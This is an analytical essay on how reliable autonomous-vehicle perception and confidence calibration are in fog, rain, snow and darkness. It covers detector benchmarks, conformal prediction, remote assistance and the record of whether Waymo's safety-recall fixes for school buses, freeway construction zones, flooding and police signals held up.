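Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K. They then tested them without adjustment on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from another driving dataset, ACDC. Three detectors were versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, and the other two were Faster R-CNN and DETR, a detection transformer. Accuracy here means mean average precision, which summarises precision and detection rate over all score thresholds, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

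| Detector | Accuracy lost in fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Calibration error, clear days | Highest calibration error, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| YOLOv8m | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| YOLO11m | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 0.202 | 0.284 |
| DETR | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 0.438 | 0.579 |

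All three YOLO detectors lost more than half their accuracy at night, yet their confidence scores were slightly better calibrated in every bad condition than on clear days. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its accuracy, about 80% on average over the four conditions, but its scores were poorly calibrated on clear days and got worse in bad conditions. A detector can therefore keep most of its accuracy in bad conditions while its confidence scores become less reliable, or the reverse.

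The night averages overstate the loss for a typical object because each class counts equally. Buses and trucks make up half the average, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks among about 2,900 objects. YOLO11m lost 78% of its accuracy on buses and 91% on trucks, compared with 22% on cars and 35% on people. The loss on people is still serious. YOLOv8m detected 54% of people on clear days but only 32% at night, which means it missed about 566 of the 829 people in the night images. Its precision on people rose slightly, from 74% to 78%.

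Mahin and colleagues go too far in attributing the losses to weather and darkness alone, because BDD100K and ACDC also differ in their cameras and locations. Some detectors did slightly better in fog than in clear weather, presumably because the foggy scenes happened to contain easier objects. The very low calibration errors may also be misleading, since worthless detection boxes with scores near zero could have pulled the average down.

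### Why scores can stay accurate while misses rise

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reviews earlier tests with less encouraging results. Kuzucu and colleagues tested a detector on an existing version of Cityscapes with simulated fog. Isotonic regression cut the localisation-aware calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made the detector less accurate. Oksuz and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on BDD100K. At the chosen threshold, only 13% of its detections were false, but it missed 58% of the objects, even though a box needed an overlap of just 0.1 to count as correct.

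These results are consistent with the low YOLO figures when missed objects and confidence scores are assessed separately. The next table shows an invented detector that is perfectly calibrated by day and by night.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians present | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detections scored 0.9 | 600, of which 540 correct | 200, of which 180 correct |
| Detections scored 0.5 | 200, of which 100 correct | 300, of which 150 correct |
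| Pedestrians missed | 360 | 670 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |

The calibration formula compares scores with precision, so it doesn't count missed pedestrians. A detector that found one pedestrian in a thousand and gave that detection a score of 1.0 would have a calibration error of zero. A detector could realistically fail this way in the dark. The image contains less evidence, so the network computes lower scores and boxes drop below the threshold, though the remaining boxes may be as reliable as before.

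Unfamiliar conditions can also make confidence scores too low. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a separate model that estimates the probability that each YOLO box contains a real object. On ordinary BDD100K images, its calibration error was only 0.0011. In real fog from another dataset, about 17% of the boxes given a probability near 9% contained real objects. A car that discarded these boxes as improbable would have discarded almost twice as many real objects as its developer expected.

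### Damaged sensor data and a new city

*Query2Uncertainty* gives the most detailed results for the three-dimensional boxes that a planner uses. It fitted the calibration for one camera-based and one lidar-based detector on 40% of the nuScenes validation data and tested it on the rest. It then repeated the test on copies of the data with ten kinds of simulated damage, each at three strengths. The table gives the detection calibration error in percent, with a separate correction for each class.

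| Method | Camera, original data | Camera, damaged data | Lidar, original data | Lidar, damaged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with feature density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Recalibration loses much of its benefit on damaged data, where the camera detector's error more than doubles and the lidar detector's almost quadruples. The paper describes ordinary recalibration under damage as close to no recalibration. That is true of the camera detector when one correction is used for all classes (an error of 12.0, against 13.0 without recalibration). But with a separate correction for each class, recalibration still removes over 40% of the camera detector's error and about two thirds of the lidar detector's.

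Whether an error of 7 percentage points is tolerable depends on how the developer uses the confidence scores. If the scores predict that 90% of detections are correct but only 83% are, the car gets 17 false detections per hundred instead of 10, or 70% more than predicted. But a rule that brakes whenever the probability exceeds 2% would behave almost the same, since nearly all of these detections score far above that limit.

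The last row of the table adds a measure of how familiar each object is. Before it outputs a box, this type of detector represents each candidate object as a list of 256 numbers. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the lists from correct detections in training. The calibrator changes a new object's score by more if its list falls in a region where those training lists were sparse, which means the object is unfamiliar. On damaged data, this reduced the ordinary calibration error only slightly. It reduced the localisation-aware error more, from 24.3 to 22.2 for the camera and from 11.1 to 9.3 for lidar.

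Density also helped when the camera detector was trained and calibrated on drives in Boston and tested in Singapore. The raw scores had an error of 10.1, isotonic regression reduced it to 5.1, and adding density reduced it to 3.6. This is better evidence than the simulated damage because the drives were real. But it covers only one pair of cities in one dataset, recorded with the same sensors, so it leaves out much of what changes when a company puts a new vehicle in a new place.

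### Confidence that a space is empty

All these measures apply only to objects the detector reports. An ordinary detector doesn't estimate the probability that the rest of the road is clear. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* presents a model designed to estimate that probability.

For every pixel of an image, its network outputs an intensity, which is the expected number of object centres per unit of area at that point. Adding up the intensity over a region gives Λ, the expected number of centres inside it. If the objects follow a Poisson process, the standard model for points scattered at random, the probability that the region contains none is

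P(empty) = e^(−Λ)

A region with an expected object count of Λ = 0.05 has a 95.1% probability of being empty. Two such regions side by side have a combined Λ of 0.10 and a 90.5% probability of both being empty. The training penalty for an image is the total intensity over the whole image minus the sum of the log intensities at the labelled object centres. The first term increases the penalty when the network predicts objects on empty road, and the second increases it when the network assigns low intensity to places where there are objects, so the network learns from empty space as well as from objects.

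An alternative is a network that labels each pixel as road or something else. The probability that a patch of 1,000 pixels is all road is then the product of the 1,000 pixel probabilities. Even if each one is 0.999, the product is only 0.37. This is too low because multiplying treats the pixels as independent, when neighbouring pixels are nearly always right or wrong together. In a test on 500 Cityscapes images, the researchers drew 50 random regions per image and checked whether each was empty. For regions of 1,000 pixels, the calibration error was 0.22 with pixel labels and 0.003 with the new model.

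That figure is for the probability that a region contains no object's centre. The back of a lorry can fill a region while the lorry's centre lies outside it, so the planner needs the probability that no part of any object reaches into the region. The researchers estimated this too, by also predicting the width and height of each box. The calibration error was 0.084 for the same region size and network, nearly 30 times as large. The new models were also less accurate at finding objects, with a mean average precision between 49% and 55%, against 59% for Faster R-CNN.

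A further limit of the test, which matters more in unfamiliar conditions, is that "empty" means free of the people and vehicles that annotators had labelled. A mattress on the carriageway has no label, so the network learns to treat it as background and can be confident and wrong about it. According to the paper, the probabilities cover randomness the network learned from its data, and ignorance of new conditions needs a separate estimate. The test also used random regions from all over an image, which are easier to judge than the strip of road the car is about to enter. Estimating whether a region is empty is the right approach, but these results don't show that the estimates would be reliable on a snow-covered road.

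### How software detects unfamiliar input

Other methods try to detect unusual inputs, regardless of what objects the detector reports. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual signals, including distances in feature space, energy scores and reconstruction error.

Distance in feature space works like the density in Query2Uncertainty. The software compares the network's internal description of an image with stored descriptions from training. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, divides the difference in each direction by the usual spread in that direction. If one feature usually varies by 2 units and another by 0.5, a difference of 3 units counts as 1.5 for the first and 6 for the second. Another version measures the distance to the few nearest training examples.

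An energy score uses the logits, a classifier's raw outputs:

*E* = −ln Σ e^*z*

The sum runs over the logits *z* of all classes. Suppose a classifier with three classes computes logits of 8, 1 and 0 for a familiar car, and 2, −5 and −6 for a strange object. The conversion to probabilities depends only on the differences between logits, so both objects get a probability of 99.9% for the first class. The car's energy is −8 and the strange object's is −2, because energy also reflects the weaker total response to the strange object. A developer can set an alarm for energies above a chosen limit.

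Reconstruction error comes from a network that compresses an image and then tries to restore it. A network trained on ordinary scenes restores them well, so a large error suggests a scene unlike those in training. Mao and colleagues used this signal on a small model car whose software predicted from a camera image whether the car would stay on its track. The calibrator was trained on ordinary images and artificially altered ones, then tested with real darkness, real blur, a steering bias and a processing delay. Its average calibration error was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best competing method.

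They also tested a second signal, based partly on the steering commands, because steering and delay faults don't directly alter the camera image. It added little, because a car with faulty steering soon drifts to places where the images look unusual. The monitor can therefore be simpler, but it can detect these faults from the image only after the car has begun to go wrong. Late detection matters more on a road than on a model track, where it only spoils a lap, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second.

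### When several networks miss the same sign

The other common approach is an ensemble, in which the developer runs several networks on the same image and treats disagreement among them as a warning. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach at NIST, the American standards institute, with five detectors and one object, a stop sign. In a driving simulator, a car approached the sign at 30 mph under 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstruction. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more severe weather, more kinds of obstruction and altered signs.

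At that speed, the researchers calculated a stopping distance of 25.55 metres on dry asphalt. They called perception safe if the five detectors' average score reached 0.75 before the car was that close to the sign, then stayed at or above that level. Perception met this standard in many scenarios. Fog and low light lowered the score most, especially when something was also in front of the sign.

In one scenario, the weather was clear and a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The average score was effectively zero at 25.55 metres and passed 0.75 only when the car was within about 13.5 metres. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, the average rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later and passed 0.75 only at about 12.5 metres. A planner that reacted directly to such a score might begin to brake and then stop braking.

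The detectors disagreed strongly for part of each approach, which supports the use of an ensemble. But in the ambulance scenario, the disagreement appeared too late. When the car had to start braking, the average of the five scores was zero. Scores can't be negative, so all five were zero and the detectors agreed perfectly, as they would on an empty road. Disagreement also shrank in bright weather as the car approached a sign whose colour, contrast and texture the researchers had altered, while the average score dropped from about 0.65 to 0.15. Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal a doubtful detection, but like calibration error, it doesn't account for an object that every detector misses.

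This test is harsher than real driving in that all five detectors had trained on everyday photographs instead of driving data, and they worked without the tracking and map a real car would also use. It is lenient in that the researchers kept the dry-road stopping distance in the rain. By their own formula, a car on wet asphalt may need about 51 metres to stop, so in some rainy scenarios that passed, the car would be unable to stop in time. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests with a real vehicle, and report that perception got worse there as they expected from the simulations.

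### False alarms when strange scenes are rare

Public benchmarks such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan can test whether software finds unexpected objects on the road, using labels for each pixel, while CODA uses boxes around unusual objects in driving scenes. A common measure on the pixel benchmarks is the false-alarm rate when the software is set to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to unexpected objects. At a rate of 1%, the software wrongly flags about 20,000 ordinary pixels in an image of 2 million. A filter can remove them if they are scattered, but if they lie together, they cover a square about 140 pixels wide, which looks like an obstacle to the planning software.

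The same arithmetic applies to alarms about whole scenes. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 1% of familiar ones, and one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar.

| | Scenes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only about one alarm in 106 is then justified. A developer could accept this if an alarm only makes the car leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, but such an alarm would be useless as a reason to stop in traffic or call for help. Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar scenes. A benchmark built around unusual objects contains far more of them than a road does, so it doesn't show which balance is right.

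### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal methods offer something the other techniques lack, a mathematical limit on misses that holds for any detector, however poor its scores. The version for detectors is called conformal risk control. The developer chooses a limit α for the average share of objects missed per image, then measures that share, *R*, on *n* labelled calibration images at different score thresholds. The method picks the highest threshold for which

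(*n* × *R* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The expected share of missed objects in the next image is then at most α. The added 1 is the share missed in that image in the worst case, when the detector misses every object. The proof requires the calibration images and the new one to be exchangeable, which means the new image is as likely as any other to be the hard one, as if they had all been shuffled together.

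Suppose α is 20%. With 99 calibration images, *R* may be at most 19.2%, and with 9 images at most 11.1%.

| Score threshold | Average share missed | Allowed with 99 images | Allowed with 9 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | No | No |
| 0.3 | 22% | No | No |
| 0.2 | 18% | Yes | No |
| 0.1 | 12% | Yes | No |
| 0.05 | 9% | Yes | Yes |

The developer with 99 images sets the threshold at 0.2, while the one with 9 must use 0.05 and accept more false detections. With three images or fewer, no threshold could satisfy the rule. The rule accounts for small sample sizes, which is an advantage over isotonic regression, since that method can assign a probability of 1.0 based on a few cases that happened to be correct.

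Road conditions break the assumption that images are shuffled. Fog and darkness last for hours, so the next image resembles the previous thousand much more than it resembles a random one from the calibration set. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* tested a large YOLO detector with a limit of 20% on missed objects. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night. On another dataset, using one threshold for all weather led to 25% of objects being missed in fog, and the miss rate exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random repetitions.

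Setting a separate threshold for each condition restored the limit, but at night it produced between 43 and 117 false detections per image, too many for a planner to handle. This approach also requires the car to detect which condition it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators tested couldn't reliably identify fog. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a score of 0.001, so no threshold could guarantee a limit of 10%.

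The theory can allow for conditions that differ from the calibration data, but the guaranteed limit rises with the size of the difference, which nobody can calculate for conditions they haven't sampled. Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the average across conditions. If 90% of driving is by day with a miss rate of 16%, and 10% is at night with a miss rate of 36%, the overall miss rate is 18%. The fleet meets its 20% limit, but people who cross the road after dark face a miss rate twice the average.

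Conformal prediction is therefore best for conditions that the developer can name and sample in advance, because its guarantee doesn't extend to unfamiliar ones.

### What a car can do when it is unsure

If the software does detect its own uncertainty, slowing down is the simplest response and often enough. In the ambulance scenario, the detectors recognised the stop sign at about 13.5 metres. With a one-second reaction time, a car can stop within that distance from about 31 km/h on dry asphalt and 22 km/h on a wet road, according to the formula of Vassilev and colleagues. The same poor detectors would therefore be adequate in a slower car. But the car needs a signal to slow down before the detectors recognise the sign, and all five scores were zero.

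Stopping protects people only if the car stops somewhere safe, and a car that stops in the middle of a junction creates a new hazard. Robotaxi companies therefore also use remote assistance, in which the car sends its sensor data to a person who answers a question, such as whether a traffic light is red. Koopman argues that this works only if the car asks for help when it needs it, the assistant understands the scene, there is enough time and authority to resolve the problem, and the assistant makes no mistake that the car can't catch.

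He regards the first as a huge technical challenge, because machine learning models tend to be overconfident in situations they weren't trained on. The evidence above supports him in part. The YOLO detectors' scores, for example, did not become too high in new conditions. But a system can still fail to ask for help if it doesn't detect a pedestrian at all, because without a box there is no low score to trigger the request.

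Time also limits what remote assistance can do. According to Koopman, an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene and might have to review earlier footage, such as to find a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 280 metres in 20 seconds. Remote assistance can help a car that has stopped or is crawling and can't determine how to continue, but it is too slow to help one that fails to detect a person 40 metres ahead. Companies' claims that remote help is the answer to rare situations therefore apply only to situations that develop slowly.

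### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled during a power cut in San Francisco and blocked traffic across the city. Yoshida describes the incident in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* and attributes it to an event the cars had not trained for. She doesn't establish why each car stopped, so it is unclear how many had failed to recognise something and how many were waiting for an answer.

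A single dead traffic light is a fairly ordinary problem, and Koopman told Yoshida that a robotaxi should at least be able to handle one. If 98% of cars get it right, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 cars in trouble during an emergency. Human drivers react to a junction with a dead light in different ways, so their mistakes are partly independent, whereas cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same time, causing a common-cause failure across a city.

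An invented example shows how requests for help can pile up even if every car behaves sensibly. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has 20 remote assistants and each request takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can answer 2,400 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car asks once every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour, and the cars hardly wait. Then the power fails, and after every three minutes of driving, each car reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out and asks for confirmation. The assistants can now answer each car only once every 25 minutes. The car drives for three of those minutes and spends nearly all the rest waiting. At any moment, about 860 cars are stopped in the queue.

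If the cars requested help at only one dark junction in ten, the same 20 assistants could keep up. Lowering the confidence a car needs before it proceeds would achieve this, but it would also send more cars through junctions they had misjudged. A developer can't choose well between these two risks unless the confidence scores stay reliable in a power cut, and data from normal days contains few examples for checking that. Koopman also asks companies to plan how they would staff such a surge in requests.

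He suggested to Yoshida that San Francisco hold a full rehearsal for robotaxis, like the emergency exercise that American airports must stage every three years. This is a good way to find overloaded phone lines and wrong assumptions about staffing, which no test of a detector would reveal. It would reveal less about how cars recognise an unplanned emergency, because the organisers would choose the emergency in advance.

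### Counting silent misses

Settling the dispute requires knowing how often a car misses something important without any sign of uncertainty, which none of these studies reports. A developer could measure this by freezing the software and all its thresholds, then testing the car, with a safety driver aboard, in conditions chosen in advance because the training data lacks them, such as the first snowfall in a new city. The labels would have to come from equipment other than the car's own sensors, such as roadside lidar or location trackers carried by volunteers.

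For each person or obstacle in the car's path, the test would record whether the software had detected the object by the last point where the car could still stop comfortably. It would also record whether any of the software's signals, including low confidence that the space ahead was empty, had by then made the car slow down enough or ask for help. A silent miss is an undetected object that led to neither response. Testers would also have to count unnecessary slowdowns and requests for help per hour, because a car could avoid all silent misses by constantly slowing down or asking for help.

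A developer needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a silent miss to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 ends in one. Each condition in the claim, such as snow or fog, requires its own 3,000. Staged encounters on a closed road could supply many of these within weeks. The developer could then compare the results with the same measurement on clear, familiar days. If silent misses were about as rare in snow, with a tolerable number of false alarms, those who trust confidence scores would be right about that condition. If silent misses became much more common while calibration error stayed low, calibrated scores would be the wrong evidence for letting a driverless car operate in snow.

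## Whether failures found on the road stay fixed

Developers often learn that a car missed an object only when somebody films the result or the car hits something. They can then correct the failure, and the case for more road miles depends on such corrections lasting. Waymo's safety recalls are the best public record for checking whether they do. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, but a recall still requires it to tell NHTSA what went wrong and when it applied a fix. Outsiders can then look for the same failure after that date.

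TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* covers the June 2026 recall, and Waymo has issued two more since. The table lists the five most recent recalls.

| Failure | Cars recalled | Fix in place | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 17 November 2025 | More violations, but no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
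| Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026, temporary limits only | Cars entered flooded streets in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 29 June 2026 | 11 more incidents from 1 October |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Still in development | Freeway rides suspended |
| Forgetting a police officer's signal | 4,488 | 6 November 2026 | Too early to tell |

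A fix has to address the stage at which the car failed. The car may fail to detect a bus (perception), detect it but misjudge what it is doing (interpretation), or understand the scene well enough and still choose the wrong action (behaviour). Waymo writes its own recall reports, so the causes below are mostly the company's account.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and thought other such incidents were very likely, because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

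The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile documented 19 violations. In one, a Waymo car drove past while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email to Waymo dated 24 November, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted.

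Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. Perception had worked, because the car had detected the bus and slowed or stopped for it. The error was in how the software interpreted the situation.

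The failure also came from an update, and regression tests are supposed to catch failures that updates introduce. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past a bus whose stop arm was still out. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, reporting no collisions and 12 related police citations. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes Waymo as saying that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance".

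The Austin district disagreed, saying that at least five violations had happened after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) put the district's total at 20 by early January, and Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) put it at 23 later that month.

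Whether this was an improvement depends on when those five violations happened. Waymo took 12 days to update all its cars, so a car that broke the law during that time could still have been running the old software. The table assumes 13 school weeks before 17 November and, leaving out holidays, about six and a half from then until 23 January.

| When the five violations happened | Violations before 17 November | Per school week | Violations after | Per school week |
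|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the roll-out | 19 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.6 |
| After the roll-out | 14 | 1.1 | 9 | 1.4 |

The 23 violations are therefore consistent with the weekly rate having fallen by more than half or risen by about a quarter. A fall is more likely, because NHTSA already knew of all 19 on 24 November, and a rise would require five violations within a week. But four violations are too few to support a firm conclusion.

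### The car that asked for help

One of the later violations had a different cause from the one in the recall. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

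The software's first decision was right, and the car requested help when it was unsure, but a person then made the final mistake. Correcting how the car judges whether it is blocking a bus would not have prevented that mistake, though better perception might have made the request unnecessary. Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, so the car did no worse than the traffic around it, but that is a low standard when children are boarding.

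The record from Atlanta also suggests that the violations had more than one cause. Blad reports that schools there had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Waymo told NHTSA that the fault behind the recall appeared only with the software released on 20 August. If any of the nine happened before the summer holidays, they must have had another cause.

### NHTSA's query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo robotaxis. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. Bot Mutiny, a little-known site, read the filing and reported in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that the total number of incidents is not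 public.

Most of Austin's 23 violations came before the fix was complete, whichever row of the table is right. NHTSA must therefore have counted incidents from later months, from other cities or from Waymo's own logs. In December, NHTSA had ordered Waymo to document similar cases, so its list may well include violations that no school camera recorded.

In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. In autumn 2025, police issued the 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, Waymo would have received about 34 citations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and 9 November 2026. Even if the expected number had been only three, the chance of receiving none would have been about 5%, so the citation rate has probably fallen by at least 90%.

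That calculation assumes that police kept issuing citations at the same rate and that the cars still met school buses as often. Citations would also stop if the fleet avoided schools at pick-up time, even with no repair to the software. Police also need a witness or a camera to issue a citation, and the incident of 22 September had neither. Still, the November fix was probably incomplete, and later changes were probably more effective. NHTSA could test this by publishing its incidents by month.

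### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Within a year it had made three corrections to how its cars handle closed lanes, and after each one, more of its cars drove into closed lanes.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars respond to closures |
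| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars |
| From 25 June | Freeway driving gradually resumes |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows its operating domain to avoid closures |
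| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |

The entries up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the signs, which is a failure of perception or interpretation. In the Bay Area, Waymo said that either the car had failed to recognise the construction zone or it had given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The second would be a failure of behaviour, since a car can detect a row of cones and still steer through a gap to avoid something else. One passenger told CBS News that in a May incident his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police behind it (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

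The June software addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one anyway. On 29 July, Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, still described regular service as beginning to return.

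The autumn incidents appear in the first of two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts eight incidents up to 6 November and three after that. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) adds that the last three happened three days after Waymo narrowed its operating domain. In those three, the cars drove through stretches that road crews had marked off with cones, and nobody was hurt.

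California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The department said driverless freeway operation posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It also noted that these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

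Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also called them "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). That description is hard to accept for 11 incidents in 40 days. The absence of collisions is somewhat reassuring, but people work on foot in these zones, and one car at freeway speed could kill several of them.

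On 25 November, Waymo's freeway rides were still suspended, while its service on city streets continued. The company was testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and working on a new remedy. California will lift its ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The perception system worked in this case, and the error was in the later decision to enter the water.

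On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. These restrictions limit where and when the cars drive, but they do not change how the cars respond to water. NHTSA accepted the restrictions as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final remedy.

About a month later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather. SFist (2026) reported that cars had again been driving into flooded areas. The interim remedy had therefore not kept every car out of the water, perhaps because a company can restrict only the places where it expects a flood. However, the recall covered only higher-speed roads. If the May incidents happened on streets with lower limits, they do not show that the fix failed, because Waymo had not tried to prevent flooding incidents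 on those streets.

### The officer behind the traffic

The other recall of 19 November concerned a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' summary of the filing, an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

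The car had detected the officer and recognized the signal, but it treated the instruction as expired once the officer was out of view. A human driver knows that the instruction applies until the officer changes it. Uber's software in Tempe had a related flaw, because it discarded an object's history each time it reclassified the object.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Waymo's report to the regulator from May with the exact day removed, probably covers the same crash. It describes a collision at 8 mph in Austin that injured nobody and left both cars needing a tow. It says the Waymo car stopped, then went on after cross traffic had cleared. It doesn't mention that the car had lost sight of the officer, so anyone sorting crashes by cause from such reports would have put this one in the wrong group.

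Waymo started updating its cars in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Less than three weeks of driving since then is too little to show whether the fix works. On the day the update was complete, a Waymo car tried to pass the patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. Those officers were also controlling traffic, but they were using their cars rather than their hands, and the update may not have been meant to cover that.

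### The three older recalls

Waymo's earlier recalls, two in 2024 and one in 2025, concerned a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains. The software mispredicted how the truck would move, which was a failure of interpretation. It gave too little weight to the damage that hitting the pole would do, so the main fault there was in behaviour. Chains are thin and hard to detect, which suggests a failure of perception.

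None of the five later recalls is about any of these objects. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* also reports that a federal investigation opened in May 2024, covering 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions, ended after Waymo updated its software. This is mild evidence that the older fixes lasted. But a repeat failure that did little damage might not have led to another recall, and nobody outside the company can say how well the cars now handle towed trucks or chains without knowing how often the cars pass them.

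These fixes would plausibly last better because a utility pole means the same thing wherever it stands, so a developer can recreate the failure and test many variations of it. A row of cones, by contrast, can close a lane, divide two open lanes or be left behind at the roadside. The car has to work out which, just as it has to work out whether a road worker is holding up a stop sign.

### Why counts without encounters can't decide

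The number of failures after a fix depends on both how often the cars met the situation and how well they handled it. The only public figure for school bus encounters is Waymo's statement, quoted by Blad, that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly".

Suppose NHTSA's hidden total is 60, with 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 40 in the 16 school weeks up to the end of March. Suppose also that before the fix the fleet met 2,000 school buses a week. It would then have had 18,000 encounters in those nine weeks, with one incident in every 900. The table shows what the 40 later incidents would mean under these assumptions.

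| School buses met per week after the fix | Encounters in 16 weeks | Violation rate | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32,000 | 1 in 800 | Up 13% |
| 3,000 | 48,000 | 1 in 1,200 | Down 25% |
| 6,000 | 96,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Down 63% |

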